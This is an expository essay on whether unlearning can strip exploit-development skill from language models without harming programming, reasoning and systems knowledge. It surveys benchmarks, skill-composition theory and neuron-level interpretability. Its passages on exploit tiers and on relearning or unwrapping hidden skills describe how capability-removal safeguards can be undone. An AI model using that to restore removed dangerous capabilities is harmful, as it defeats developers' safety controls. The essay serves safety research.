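# Removing a Composite Skill from a Language Model Without Removing the General Abilities It Is Built From

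## What is a composite skill, and what would count as removing it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and programming develop because they improve these predictions, without anyone writing their rules into the weights. In post-training, developers train the network further on chosen examples and graded attempts at tasks, which turns the text predictor into an assistant and improves particular skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes this sequence. A growing share of the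 gains in ability comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge or skills can use data filtering or unlearning. Data filtering leaves chosen documents or training targets out before or during training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a model after training so that it loses the chosen knowledge or skills. Unlearning methods usually adjust the model's weights until it does badly on the examples in a forget set, which defines what it should lose, and about as well as before on those in a retain set, which defines what it should keep.

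*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces unlearning to the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but a network's weights contain no separate record to delete. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) discussed a broader use of unlearning, which is to remove capabilities that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is harder because such a capability consists largely of abilities that developers want the model to keep.

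### Exploit development as a composite skill

A composite skill is a skill that requires using several more general abilities together. These are its component abilities, and each also has many other uses. Anything else the skill requires, such as special facts, techniques or practice in combining the components, is its skill-specific part.

Exploit development is a good example of a composite skill. It means turning a known software flaw into a working means of attack, which is different from finding the flaw. Security researchers often demonstrate a flaw with a "proof of concept", an input that triggers it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows only that the flaw is real and reachable, not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

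The distance between those two points can be long, and Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divided it into steps. Their benchmark uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly programs inside the Chrome browser. The model under test receives the vulnerable source code together with the patch that fixed it, and an automatic grader records how far the model gets. The grader checks 16 separate achievements, called capability flags, in five tiers numbered downwards from 5 to 1:

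- coverage (two flags)
- bug triggering (three flags)
- target-specific primitives (four flags)
- general-purpose primitives (five flags)
- control-flow hijack and code execution (two flags)

In this field, a primitive is a small, repeatable operation that the flaw makes possible and an attacker can build on. Each tier enables the one above it.

Most of the component abilities are easy to recognise from Lee and Brumley's account of the work, although they don't list them. Coverage means getting the faulty lines of code to run. When the patch is available, they regard this as mostly a matter of reading it, which anyone who reviews a colleague's code also does. Triggering the bug also requires writing small test programs and debugging them. A maintainer needs both abilities to reproduce a reported bug and confirm that a repair works.

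Building target-specific primitives requires detailed knowledge of how the engine stores and classifies data, and long chains of careful reasoning. Flaws in V8's compilers are especially hard to exploit because the model has to work out what each of several optimisation stages does and when it happens. Compiler engineers reason about the same things when they make the browser faster. General-purpose primitives give access outside the engine's protective boundary, its sandbox, so building them requires knowledge of operating systems and their defences, which the designers of those defences also need. Control-flow hijack and code execution require an understanding of programs at the processor level, which people who write debuggers also need, and enough planning to combine all the earlier results.

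Even the complete ladder has lawful uses. Lee and Brumley point out that security teams climb it to judge how serious a bug report is and which repairs are urgent. Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 show how fine a developer's distinctions may have to be. Anthropic lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, because it considers finding bugs a core part of writing secure software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers do it more often. Verified defenders can have blocks lifted for bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and business customers can apply to use the model for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission.

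The skill-specific part appears to include what Lee and Brumley call "technique-level recall", which the models drew on during successful attempts. It covers patterns typical of a class of flaw and known approaches to building primitives. Lee and Brumley saw little sign of models reproducing a published exploit word for word, though they do not rule it out. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill to general improvement. The two observations are compatible, since ordinary web text includes much writing about security. Neither observation shows how large the skill-specific part is. Its size matters a great deal because it is the only part that a developer could remove without touching the components.

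### Three conditions for success

Removal of a composite skill succeeds when three conditions are met together. The model must do much worse at the composite skill than before. Each component ability must stay at or very near its old level. Finally, the model must be unable to recompose the skill, which means recovering it from the retained abilities without further training on the skill.

A model may fail at a task when it answers immediately but succeed when it can reason at length. It may also succeed when the prompt includes a manual, through in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without any change to the weights. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to check for this, giving the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. The interim international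 report set a wider standard, under which the unwanted behaviour should ideally stay absent despite deliberate attempts to extract it, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of extra training. Recovery through extra training is separate from recomposition and is usually measured by the relearning cost, the amount of training data a model needs to acquire the removed skill.

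The invented scores below, out of 100, show how a method can meet any two of the conditions and miss the third. The last column gives the exploit development score when the model has reference material and ample time to reason.

| | Exploit development, unaided | Programming | Reasoning | Systems knowledge | Exploit development, with time and material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 90 | 85 | 88 | 82 |
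| Method A | 62 | 89 | 85 | 87 | 63 |
| Method B | 10 | 88 | 84 | 41 | 12 |
| Method C | 10 | 89 | 84 | 87 | 71 |

Method A removes too little of the skill, though what it removes does not come back and it does no damage. Method B removes the skill permanently, but only by badly damaging the model's knowledge of computer systems. An average over the three components would partly hide this damage, since it falls only from about 88 to 71, and a general exam with few questions about operating systems might not show it at all. The condition therefore applies to each component separately rather than to general ability. Method C has excellent results in every column except the last.

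Methods B and C also show that the conditions can conflict. The model that B produces cannot rebuild the skill because it has lost something the skill is built from. C leaves every component in place, so its model still has those components to rebuild from. Barez and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure, because even after a successful intervention, a model may reassemble the dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept. The conditions may still be compatible. If the skill-specific part is large and hard to rediscover, a model could keep all its components and still be unable to rebuild the skill.

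A model that refuses a request may still have the composite skill, so refusal does not count as removal, even though it can leave every component ability intact. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two products have identical weights, but only Fable 5 has the extra safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity work.

### A stricter meaning of unlearning

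Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would object to calling any of this unlearning, because they want to keep the word for a narrower operation with an exact definition. Let D be the training data and F, the forget set, a precisely specified part of it. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce different models, some more likely than others. Exact unlearning means that the updated model follows the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ, as long as a stated measure of the distance between them, over weights or over behaviour, stays within a tolerance τ.

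For a composite skill, a model can meet this standard and still fail the three conditions, either by keeping the skill or by losing some general ability. Suppose F contains every tutorial on exploit development in the training data. A model trained without the tutorials might still work out how to develop exploits from what it knows about programming. An unlearned model that does the same fully meets the retraining standard, yet it still has the skill. Or suppose the tutorials also taught the model something about low-level programming in general. The retrained model then programs a little worse, and a faithfully unlearned model must program worse too. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a method designed to preserve an ability that came from F may be very useful, but that it solves a different problem.

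They are right that removing the influence of certain documents and removing a skill need different tests, and that a claim to have done the first should not be taken as a claim to have done the second. But a developer worried about cyberattacks cares about what the model can do, and only indirectly about which documents taught it. Most of the safety literature uses "unlearning" more loosely, to mean making a trained model lose chosen knowledge or skills, and this is the sense that matters for composite skills.

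### Forgetting a fact and losing a skill

A developer who wants a model to forget a simple fact, such as a person's date of birth, can write it down and build the forget set from ways to state it or ask about it. There are more of these than it first seems. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing evaluations miss knowledge that resurfaces under paraphrased or indirect questions. It can also be unclear whether the model should forget what follows from the fact. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Despite these difficulties, the developer still knows which fact to remove, and a tester can ask for it in many ways and count how often the model answers correctly.

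A skill has no such list. Exploit development applies to flaws nobody has discovered yet, in programs nobody has written yet. A forget set with worked solutions to all 41 flaws in ExploitBench would not directly cover a forty-second. Some solutions also don't exist in writing. In one case Cheng and colleagues describe, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee and another expert had privately considered and dismissed as too complex. According to Lee, no public information about that technique was available. A search of the training data would therefore have found no document to put in the forget set.

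This matters because unlearning methods depend on such a set. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reviews several families of method and finds that all of them require someone to first identify what the model should forget and represent it as data. When the target is broader than a few sentences, researchers usually collect samples. To remove everything a model knows about a person or thing, for example, they gather texts about it and use those as the forget set, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. With a skill, the samples are only some examples of its use. The forgetting has to extend to all other uses, including ones nobody has thought of, without affecting ordinary programming.

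It is hard to decide how much training data to remove, as Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spiderman. Removing every copyrighted picture of him may leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. A filter that removes everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form will certainly get rid of Spiderman, but also of much else. A developer who filters out exploit tutorials faces the same choice about patch notes, debugger manuals and textbooks on computer memory, each of which helps an exploit developer a little and other programmers a lot.

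A composite skill has no obvious boundary within a network's weights. Barez and colleagues contrast knowledge, which is typically localised, with capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact and are therefore spread more widely through the weights. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that unlearning often causes collateral damage because dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary, syntax and lines of reasoning, so a change aimed at the dangerous task also affects the harmless one through the weights that both use.

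Removing a composite skill also changes how the result must be tested. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems, whose owner later demands that the model unlearn them. The model could then fail on every one of those problems and still keep the improvement in reasoning that the solutions gave it, so the evaluator has to test it on new problems. Likewise, a convincing test for exploit development needs flaws that were not used in the removal, and separate tests of the component abilities. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery.

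The contrast between facts and skills can be overstated, because a skill may depend on a handful of techniques that behave much like facts. For example, a programmer who has never learned that a function can call itself will struggle with a whole class of problems, however well they reason. If exploit development depends on techniques like this, the model's developer could list them and remove them one at a time, and the missing forget set would matter much less. This would work only if a model with all its other abilities intact could not rediscover the techniques on its own.

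## Is there anything in a composite skill beyond its components?

A developer who plans to remove the special techniques behind exploit development one at a time is assuming that such techniques exist. Exploit development might instead consist only of programming, reasoning and systems knowledge applied to the same problem. There are three main hypotheses about what makes up a composite skill, and each leads to different expectations about removing it.

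### Three hypotheses

According to the components-only hypothesis, a composite skill is just its component abilities used together. For example, someone who can write metaphors and knows about sewing can write a metaphor about sewing, and there is no separate ability to remove. If exploit development is like this, developers can weaken it only by also weakening the model's programming, reasoning or systems knowledge.

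Under the specific-part hypothesis, a composite skill depends on its components and on a further part specific to that skill. A cook who is excellent at measuring, kneading and using an oven will still struggle to make a loaf rise without knowing about yeast. Removing that knowledge would ruin the cook's bread but leave the rest of their cooking unchanged.

Under the own-machinery hypothesis, training gives the network dedicated machinery for the composite skill, though this machinery need not contain any information that the components lack. A child who first multiplies by repeated addition and later memorises the times tables has two ways to find 7 × 8. If the child forgot the tables, they could still reach 56 by adding, but more slowly. Similarly, if a developer removed the dedicated machinery, tests that demand an immediate answer would show the skill gone and its components intact. The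 model would recover much of the skill once it had time to work step by step.

A real skill may have some of each, and the little evidence from inside networks is mixed. *Break It Down* (2023) searched trained networks for parts that carry out one subroutine of a larger task. Some networks had the two subroutines in separate parts, while another had one in a small part and the other spread widely. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) trained small networks to tell whether a string of 16 bits has an odd or even number of ones. Learning this took much longer when the training data left out the simpler task of doing the same for four bits at a time. The network probably solves the four small problems first and then combines the answers, which would make the composite skill mostly reused components with a small addition of its own. The paper calls the task fairly contrived.

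### How a model can learn combinations it has never seen

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues mathematically that models can become good at skill combinations that never occur in their training text. The argument concerns only texts, skills and errors, not the network's internals.

They first divide text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece takes k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They then link each piece to its skills to form what they call the skill graph.

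To measure understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine multiple-choice questions attached to every piece of text. In a classic example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to work out who "they" are. That requires understanding pronouns, cause and effect, and how councils and demonstrations work. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions attached to pieces that need that skill.

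Training, however, improves the prediction of the next word, so the questions must be linked to prediction error. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a writer can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest, called the excess error, comes from the model misinterpreting the text. A model that answers wrongly when asked who feared violence will also do badly at predicting the sentences that follow. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions closely track the excess error. According to the scaling laws they use, which are based on measurements of many models, the excess error roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

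The difficult step is to get from fewer mistakes overall to competence at particular skills. If a model fails on 5% of the pieces, those failures might all involve the same few skills. Random links make this very unlikely. Because each piece needs a random mix of skills, any large collection of pieces involves nearly all the skills to a similar degree. So whichever pieces the model gets wrong, most skills appear mainly in pieces that it gets right. Let θ be the share of pieces with mistakes. Slightly rearranged, their theorem is that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

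H(θ) < kθ · D(βα ‖ α)

Here H is the binary entropy, which reflects the number of ways to choose the faulty pieces. D is the relative entropy, which reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate the faults in a share α of the skills. If each piece needs eight skills and the model fails on 5% of pieces, the formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 16% or less.

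The same theorem covers combinations of skills. If the pieces are joined at random into pairs, each joined piece needs 16 skills, or eight random pairs of skills. The model fails on a joined piece up to twice as often, since a mistake in either half counts. Treating each skill pair as a single skill and raising θ to 10% gives an error rate of about 31% or less for at least 80% of skill pairs. If the excess error halves, skill pairs reach the level that single skills had before. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of competence.

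The model can't have seen all these combinations, because there are too many. A list of 1,000 skills yields about 8.25 trillion different sets of five. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has at most 50 billion sentences, so there are about 165 sets for every sentence. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the sets must have learned most of those without an example.

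This is bad news for a developer who hopes to prevent a model from learning a combination by leaving examples of it out of the training text. But the theory does not establish the components-only hypothesis. Its guarantee covers most random combinations, so any particular one, such as exploit development, could be an exception. It also applies only to text like the training text. Most importantly, Arora and Goyal leave open what counts as a skill. A rare exploitation technique would count as another skill, and the model would still have to learn it from somewhere. The theory implies that models learn rare skills, and combinations containing them, later than common ones. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) extends the theory by arranging skills in levels, with advanced skills depending on simpler ones. That is closer to how exploit development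 works, but it is still a theory about skills in general.

### The Skill-Mix test

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on real models. They compiled 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly uncommon topics. For each question, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to show all the skills in a text on that topic of at most k − 1 sentences. One question called for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The researchers tried six four-skill questions themselves and took more than seven minutes per question on average.

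Another language model graded the answers. It gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. The models had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and only the best try counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations that got full marks when GPT-4 was the grader. The strict version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

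| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

To test whether GPT-4 was just repeating combinations it had read, Yu and colleagues estimated how many could occur in a corpus the size of RedPajama. They multiplied the average frequency of the skills and topics by the number of sentences. This assumes that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs. At most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would appear in the corpus. GPT-4's strict scores of 12% and 8% are higher, so some of the combinations it produced must have been new.

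The evidence from six skills is much better than the evidence from five. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the five-skill figure at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4 may have trained on more. That leaves almost no margin at five skills. The same correction would leave the six-skill figure under 0.2%, far below GPT-4's 8%.

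GPT-4's scores also fall faster than the components-only hypothesis suggests. If GPT-4 succeeded or failed at each skill independently, its 94% on two skills would imply about 97% on each one and about 83% on six together, but it scored 29% on six. The tight sentence limit may explain part of the gap, but combining skills seems to be difficult in itself.

### Combining as an ability of its own

The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues separated knowing the skills from combining them. They fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The models saw the other 48 skills, including logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's beliefs, only one at a time.

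Training on single skills alone raised LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score on individual skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs of literary and rhetorical skills barely changed, going from 17% to 15%. Mistral-7B did gain from single-skill training, perhaps because it was already better at combining skills. Training on combinations had a larger effect, raising LLaMA's success at combining three held-out skills from 4% to 37% and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. Both models also got better at combining four skills, which they had never practised.

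Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. If practice with metaphors and red herrings also helps with logic, then the ability to combine skills, which seemed like it might be specific to exploit development, is another general component. A developer could not remove it without making the model worse at most complicated tasks.

Two studies suggest that a model's ability to combine skills can be general or narrow, depending on how the model learns. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small model two reasoning skills separately, adding a new learned token to its vocabulary for each. The model could then use both skills in the same text without having practised them together. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), separately learned blocks of parameters each worked well alone on tasks with digits or database records. When a model had to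 apply two of them in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88.2% or more in two separate calls. After further training on combinations, one set of skills reached 90.4% accuracy on the combinations practised, but only 10.4% when the first skill had been left out of that training.

The results may differ because the training texts in *Skill Neologisms* often mixed the new skill with one or two others, so they included practice in combining skills. The narrow repairs in *When Skills Fail to Compose* look more like mechanisms specific to one combination. Even then, removing those mechanisms would achieve little if the model could carry out the steps one after another. Both studies concern small additions to a finished model, and abilities from pretraining may behave differently.

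### Why small losses multiply

Composite skills can appear suddenly during training even when their components improve gradually. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained one to draw shapes that could be circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small, but showed it only four of the eight combinations. The model learned those four first, and after about 20 passes through the data it could draw combinations that differed from them in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly at around the fortieth pass. Until then, the model couldn't draw it because it struggled to change colours.

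Their explanation is that the success rates of the components multiply. In a simple model, each of n abilities has a chance p of being learned at each time step, independently of the others, and the network never forgets one. The chance that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

P is 3% when each of five abilities has a 50% chance of being in place, and 77% when each has a 95% chance. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models. They also measured accuracy by multiplying the scores for shape, colour and size, so some of the suddenness comes from the measure itself.

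The same multiplication can be used in reverse to work out what would remove a skill. Suppose a task has five steps, each using a different component, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently and one failure ruins the task, the model succeeds 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. If the task also needs a skill-specific part that the model supplies with probability q, overall success is c⁵ × q, where c is the success rate of each component. The table shows three ways to bring overall success down to 10%.

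| | Components | Skill-specific part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 95% each | 100% | 77% |
| Lower all the components | 63% each | 100% | 10% |
| Lower one component | 12% for one, 95% for the others | 100% | 10% |
| Lower the skill-specific part | 95% each | 13% | 10% |

A model that gets only 63% of ordinary programming and reasoning steps right would be of little use. Lowering only one component leaves the other four intact but destroys that one. Developers would like the specific-part hypothesis to be true because the whole loss would then fall on something that no other task needs, as in the last row.

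How much damage to the components harms the composite skill depends heavily on the length of the task. If each of twenty steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. Lowering each step to 89% reduces that to about 10%. When a sufficiently long skill is removed, a modest loss in every component might therefore account for most of the drop in performance.

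But this assumes the steps fail independently. If a model always got either every step right or every step wrong, five steps at 95% would succeed 95% of the time, and each component would have to fall to 10% to reduce success on the whole task to 10%. Repeated attempts also weaken the result, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

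### From short texts to long technical tasks

When a short text combines several skills, they can come in any order, and a weak metaphor doesn't spoil the red herring next to it. But the tiers of exploit development build on one another, so a small error can make everything after it useless.

The case for extending the Skill-Mix results to such work begins with mathematics. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes 210 questions, each requiring two skills from different parts of the MATH test. For most models, the score on the new questions was close to the square of the score on MATH, as expected if a model must succeed at two independent skills. GPT-4 Omni scored 77.5% on MATH, which squares to 60.1%, and 60.3% on the new questions. Some of this agreement may be luck, because human editors changed 130 of the questions and were encouraged to make them harder.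 Three of the five models trained to reason at length scored clearly above the square of their MATH scores, including a small DeepSeek model that scored 63% rather than the expected 53%. Their training seems to have made them better at combining skills they already had.

Models can also complete long chains of steps more often than multiplying the success rates of the steps predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks that involved sending requests to online services. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. (Both figures exclude two groups of chains containing many that no model passed.) One reason is that the grader did not check every intermediate result. Another is that a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a chain tends to succeed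 at the later ones, so failures are concentrated in fewer chains. Removing a composite skill through its components therefore requires weakening them more than in the five-step example.

Wan and colleagues also found that allowing repeated attempts hides differences between models. Every model solved 85% to 92% of the tasks when one success in five attempts was enough, but the range was 42% to 86% when all five had to succeed. A removal method that only made a model less reliable might therefore look effective on a single-attempt test and still leave the skill available to an attacker who keeps trying.

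However, there is good evidence that technical steps interfere with one another. *CodeWalk* (2026) chained programming problems together and found that frontier models did much worse as the chains grew, and that their failures on the separate problems could not fully explain the drop. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete four in a row 33% of the time, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which putting mistakes into a model's record of its earlier work made its later steps less accurate. It also explains how success rates can be higher or lower than independence predicts, since recovering from mistakes raises them and linked failures can raise or lower them.

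Even the way success rates fall as tasks get longer is in dispute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across many tasks can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent fall in risk even if the risk within each task were constant. A developer can therefore use the five-step calculation to compare ways to remove a skill, but not to predict how far a real skill will fall.

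A more basic difficulty is that the Skill-Mix test could hardly have detected a skill-specific part, because Yu and colleagues dropped skills that were too specialised or hard to combine with others, and their prompts defined each remaining skill and gave an example. Technical tasks can need an operation that none of the practised components includes. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised basic operations on data structures and then had to build a more complicated structure, which also required splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The practice helped little because splitting was new to them.

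I think the case for carry-over is right on one point, that a model can master a particular combination of skills without seeing examples of it, in both mathematics and writing.

 

It does not show that a given technical skill lacks a part of its own, and for exploit development the evidence is mixed. The models' reliance on remembered techniques suggests that exploit development has such a part. But Lee and Brumley attribute public models' limit on the upper tiers in May 2026 to the models' reasoning, which is a component. Mythos Preview, which was not public, almost always got from target-specific to general-purpose primitives, and went on to the final tier in about 18 of 21 cases. A stronger model may both reason better and remember more techniques, so comparing two models can't separate these explanations. Changing a single model and testing its components before and after could separate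 them.

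## Can a skill be cut out of a trained network?

Researchers can find the parts of a trained network that take part in a task, delete or alter them, and test the same model before and after. This can remove a composite skill without damaging other abilities only if some of the parts behind the skill are used for nothing else.

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the information that reaches its layer, then adds a fixed pattern to that information, scaled by the activation. A circuit is a group of heads or neurons that together perform a task.

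### Parts that serve several tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two simple tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small early model. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the colour task, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. To find the attention heads that mattered, the researchers replaced one head's output with its output for a slightly different prompt and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell.

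Both circuits begin with heads that respond to a repeated word, such as "Robert" or the object in the question, and both end with "mover" heads that copy a word into the answer. In between, the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses a different group of heads to steer them towards the right object. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 belonged to both.

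Deleting the mover heads would therefore ruin performance on both tasks. A developer who wanted to remove only the name task would have to target the four heads that the colour circuit does not rely on. Even these heads were active during the colour task, but their signal was too noisy to help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the name circuit, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Although the adjustment came from outside the model, it shows that a model can contain nearly all the machinery for a task and still do badly at it. A model that scores low on a task after deletion could likewise still contain nearly all the machinery for it.

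Tasks do not always share parts. Merullo and colleagues point to a circuit for comparing numbers that shares essentially nothing with the circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews later work and warns against assuming, in a new case, that tasks either do or do not share parts.

The evidence suggests, though, that the abilities behind exploit development share neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) located the neurons behind 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks in the same domain used substantially overlapping neurons, while tasks in different domains used largely distinct ones. Arithmetic, logic and code comprehension all fall under formal reasoning. A developer might therefore separate social reasoning from programming fairly easily,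 but exploit development is in the same domain as the abilities that must be kept when it is removed.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for sums written in symbols, in program code and in word problems. The three rankings overlapped most among roughly the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and the overlap then gradually declined, so the most important neurons were also the most likely to be shared. Closely related skills have even fewer neurons of their own. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports difficulty finding neurons specific to C# or Java, two programming languages that resemble several others.

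### A thin change over an intact ability

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects abilities the model already has. They trained small networks to count how often certain letters occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so a network could keep counting a and add one.

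When b had been rare in the original training, the networks seem to have done this. They then did badly when asked to count a, as if they had lost the ability. But if the fine-tuning had been gentle, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it, and a simple readout from the middle layers could still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a "wrapper" around the old ability.

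The researchers looked for the same effect in models trained on simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop following instructions to include a plot twist. They then trained them on twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen twists in its original training. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist after various amounts of this retraining, for two of the fine-tuning procedures.

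| | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Filtering alone left many twists in place. With randomisation added, the model wrote no more twists than the control, so anyone testing only its behaviour would have concluded that the skill was gone. But after thirty steps of training, the model was ahead of the control, which showed that some of the ability had remained hidden. The control eventually caught up, so the hidden ability only gave the model a head start.

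These were small models, and a plot twist is much simpler than a technical skill. In some cases, stronger fine-tuning also changed the letter-counting networks more deeply. Still, more recent work on larger models supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, and that most of the unlearning methods tested on security knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. Undoing the wrapper is enough to recover a hidden skill, so the model does not have to recompose it.

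### Why single-purpose neurons would not be enough

For years, many researchers thought individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If so, deleting any neuron could damage unrelated abilities.

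In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this picture in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly in stories about other voyages and about steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide.

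The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), broadly agrees but is more cautious. It studied another Qwen model and found that most neurons have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest, although some mix unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

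Even if every neuron had exactly one job, a composite skill might have no neurons of its own, so removing the neurons it uses could also damage other skills. Similarly, a typewriter has a key for each letter but none for the word "zebra", and removing the Z key to stop people from typing "zebra" would also stop them from typing "pizza".

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that works much like this. It adds the word "John" to the output both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function, but deleting it to weaken the model's knowledge of security tools would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

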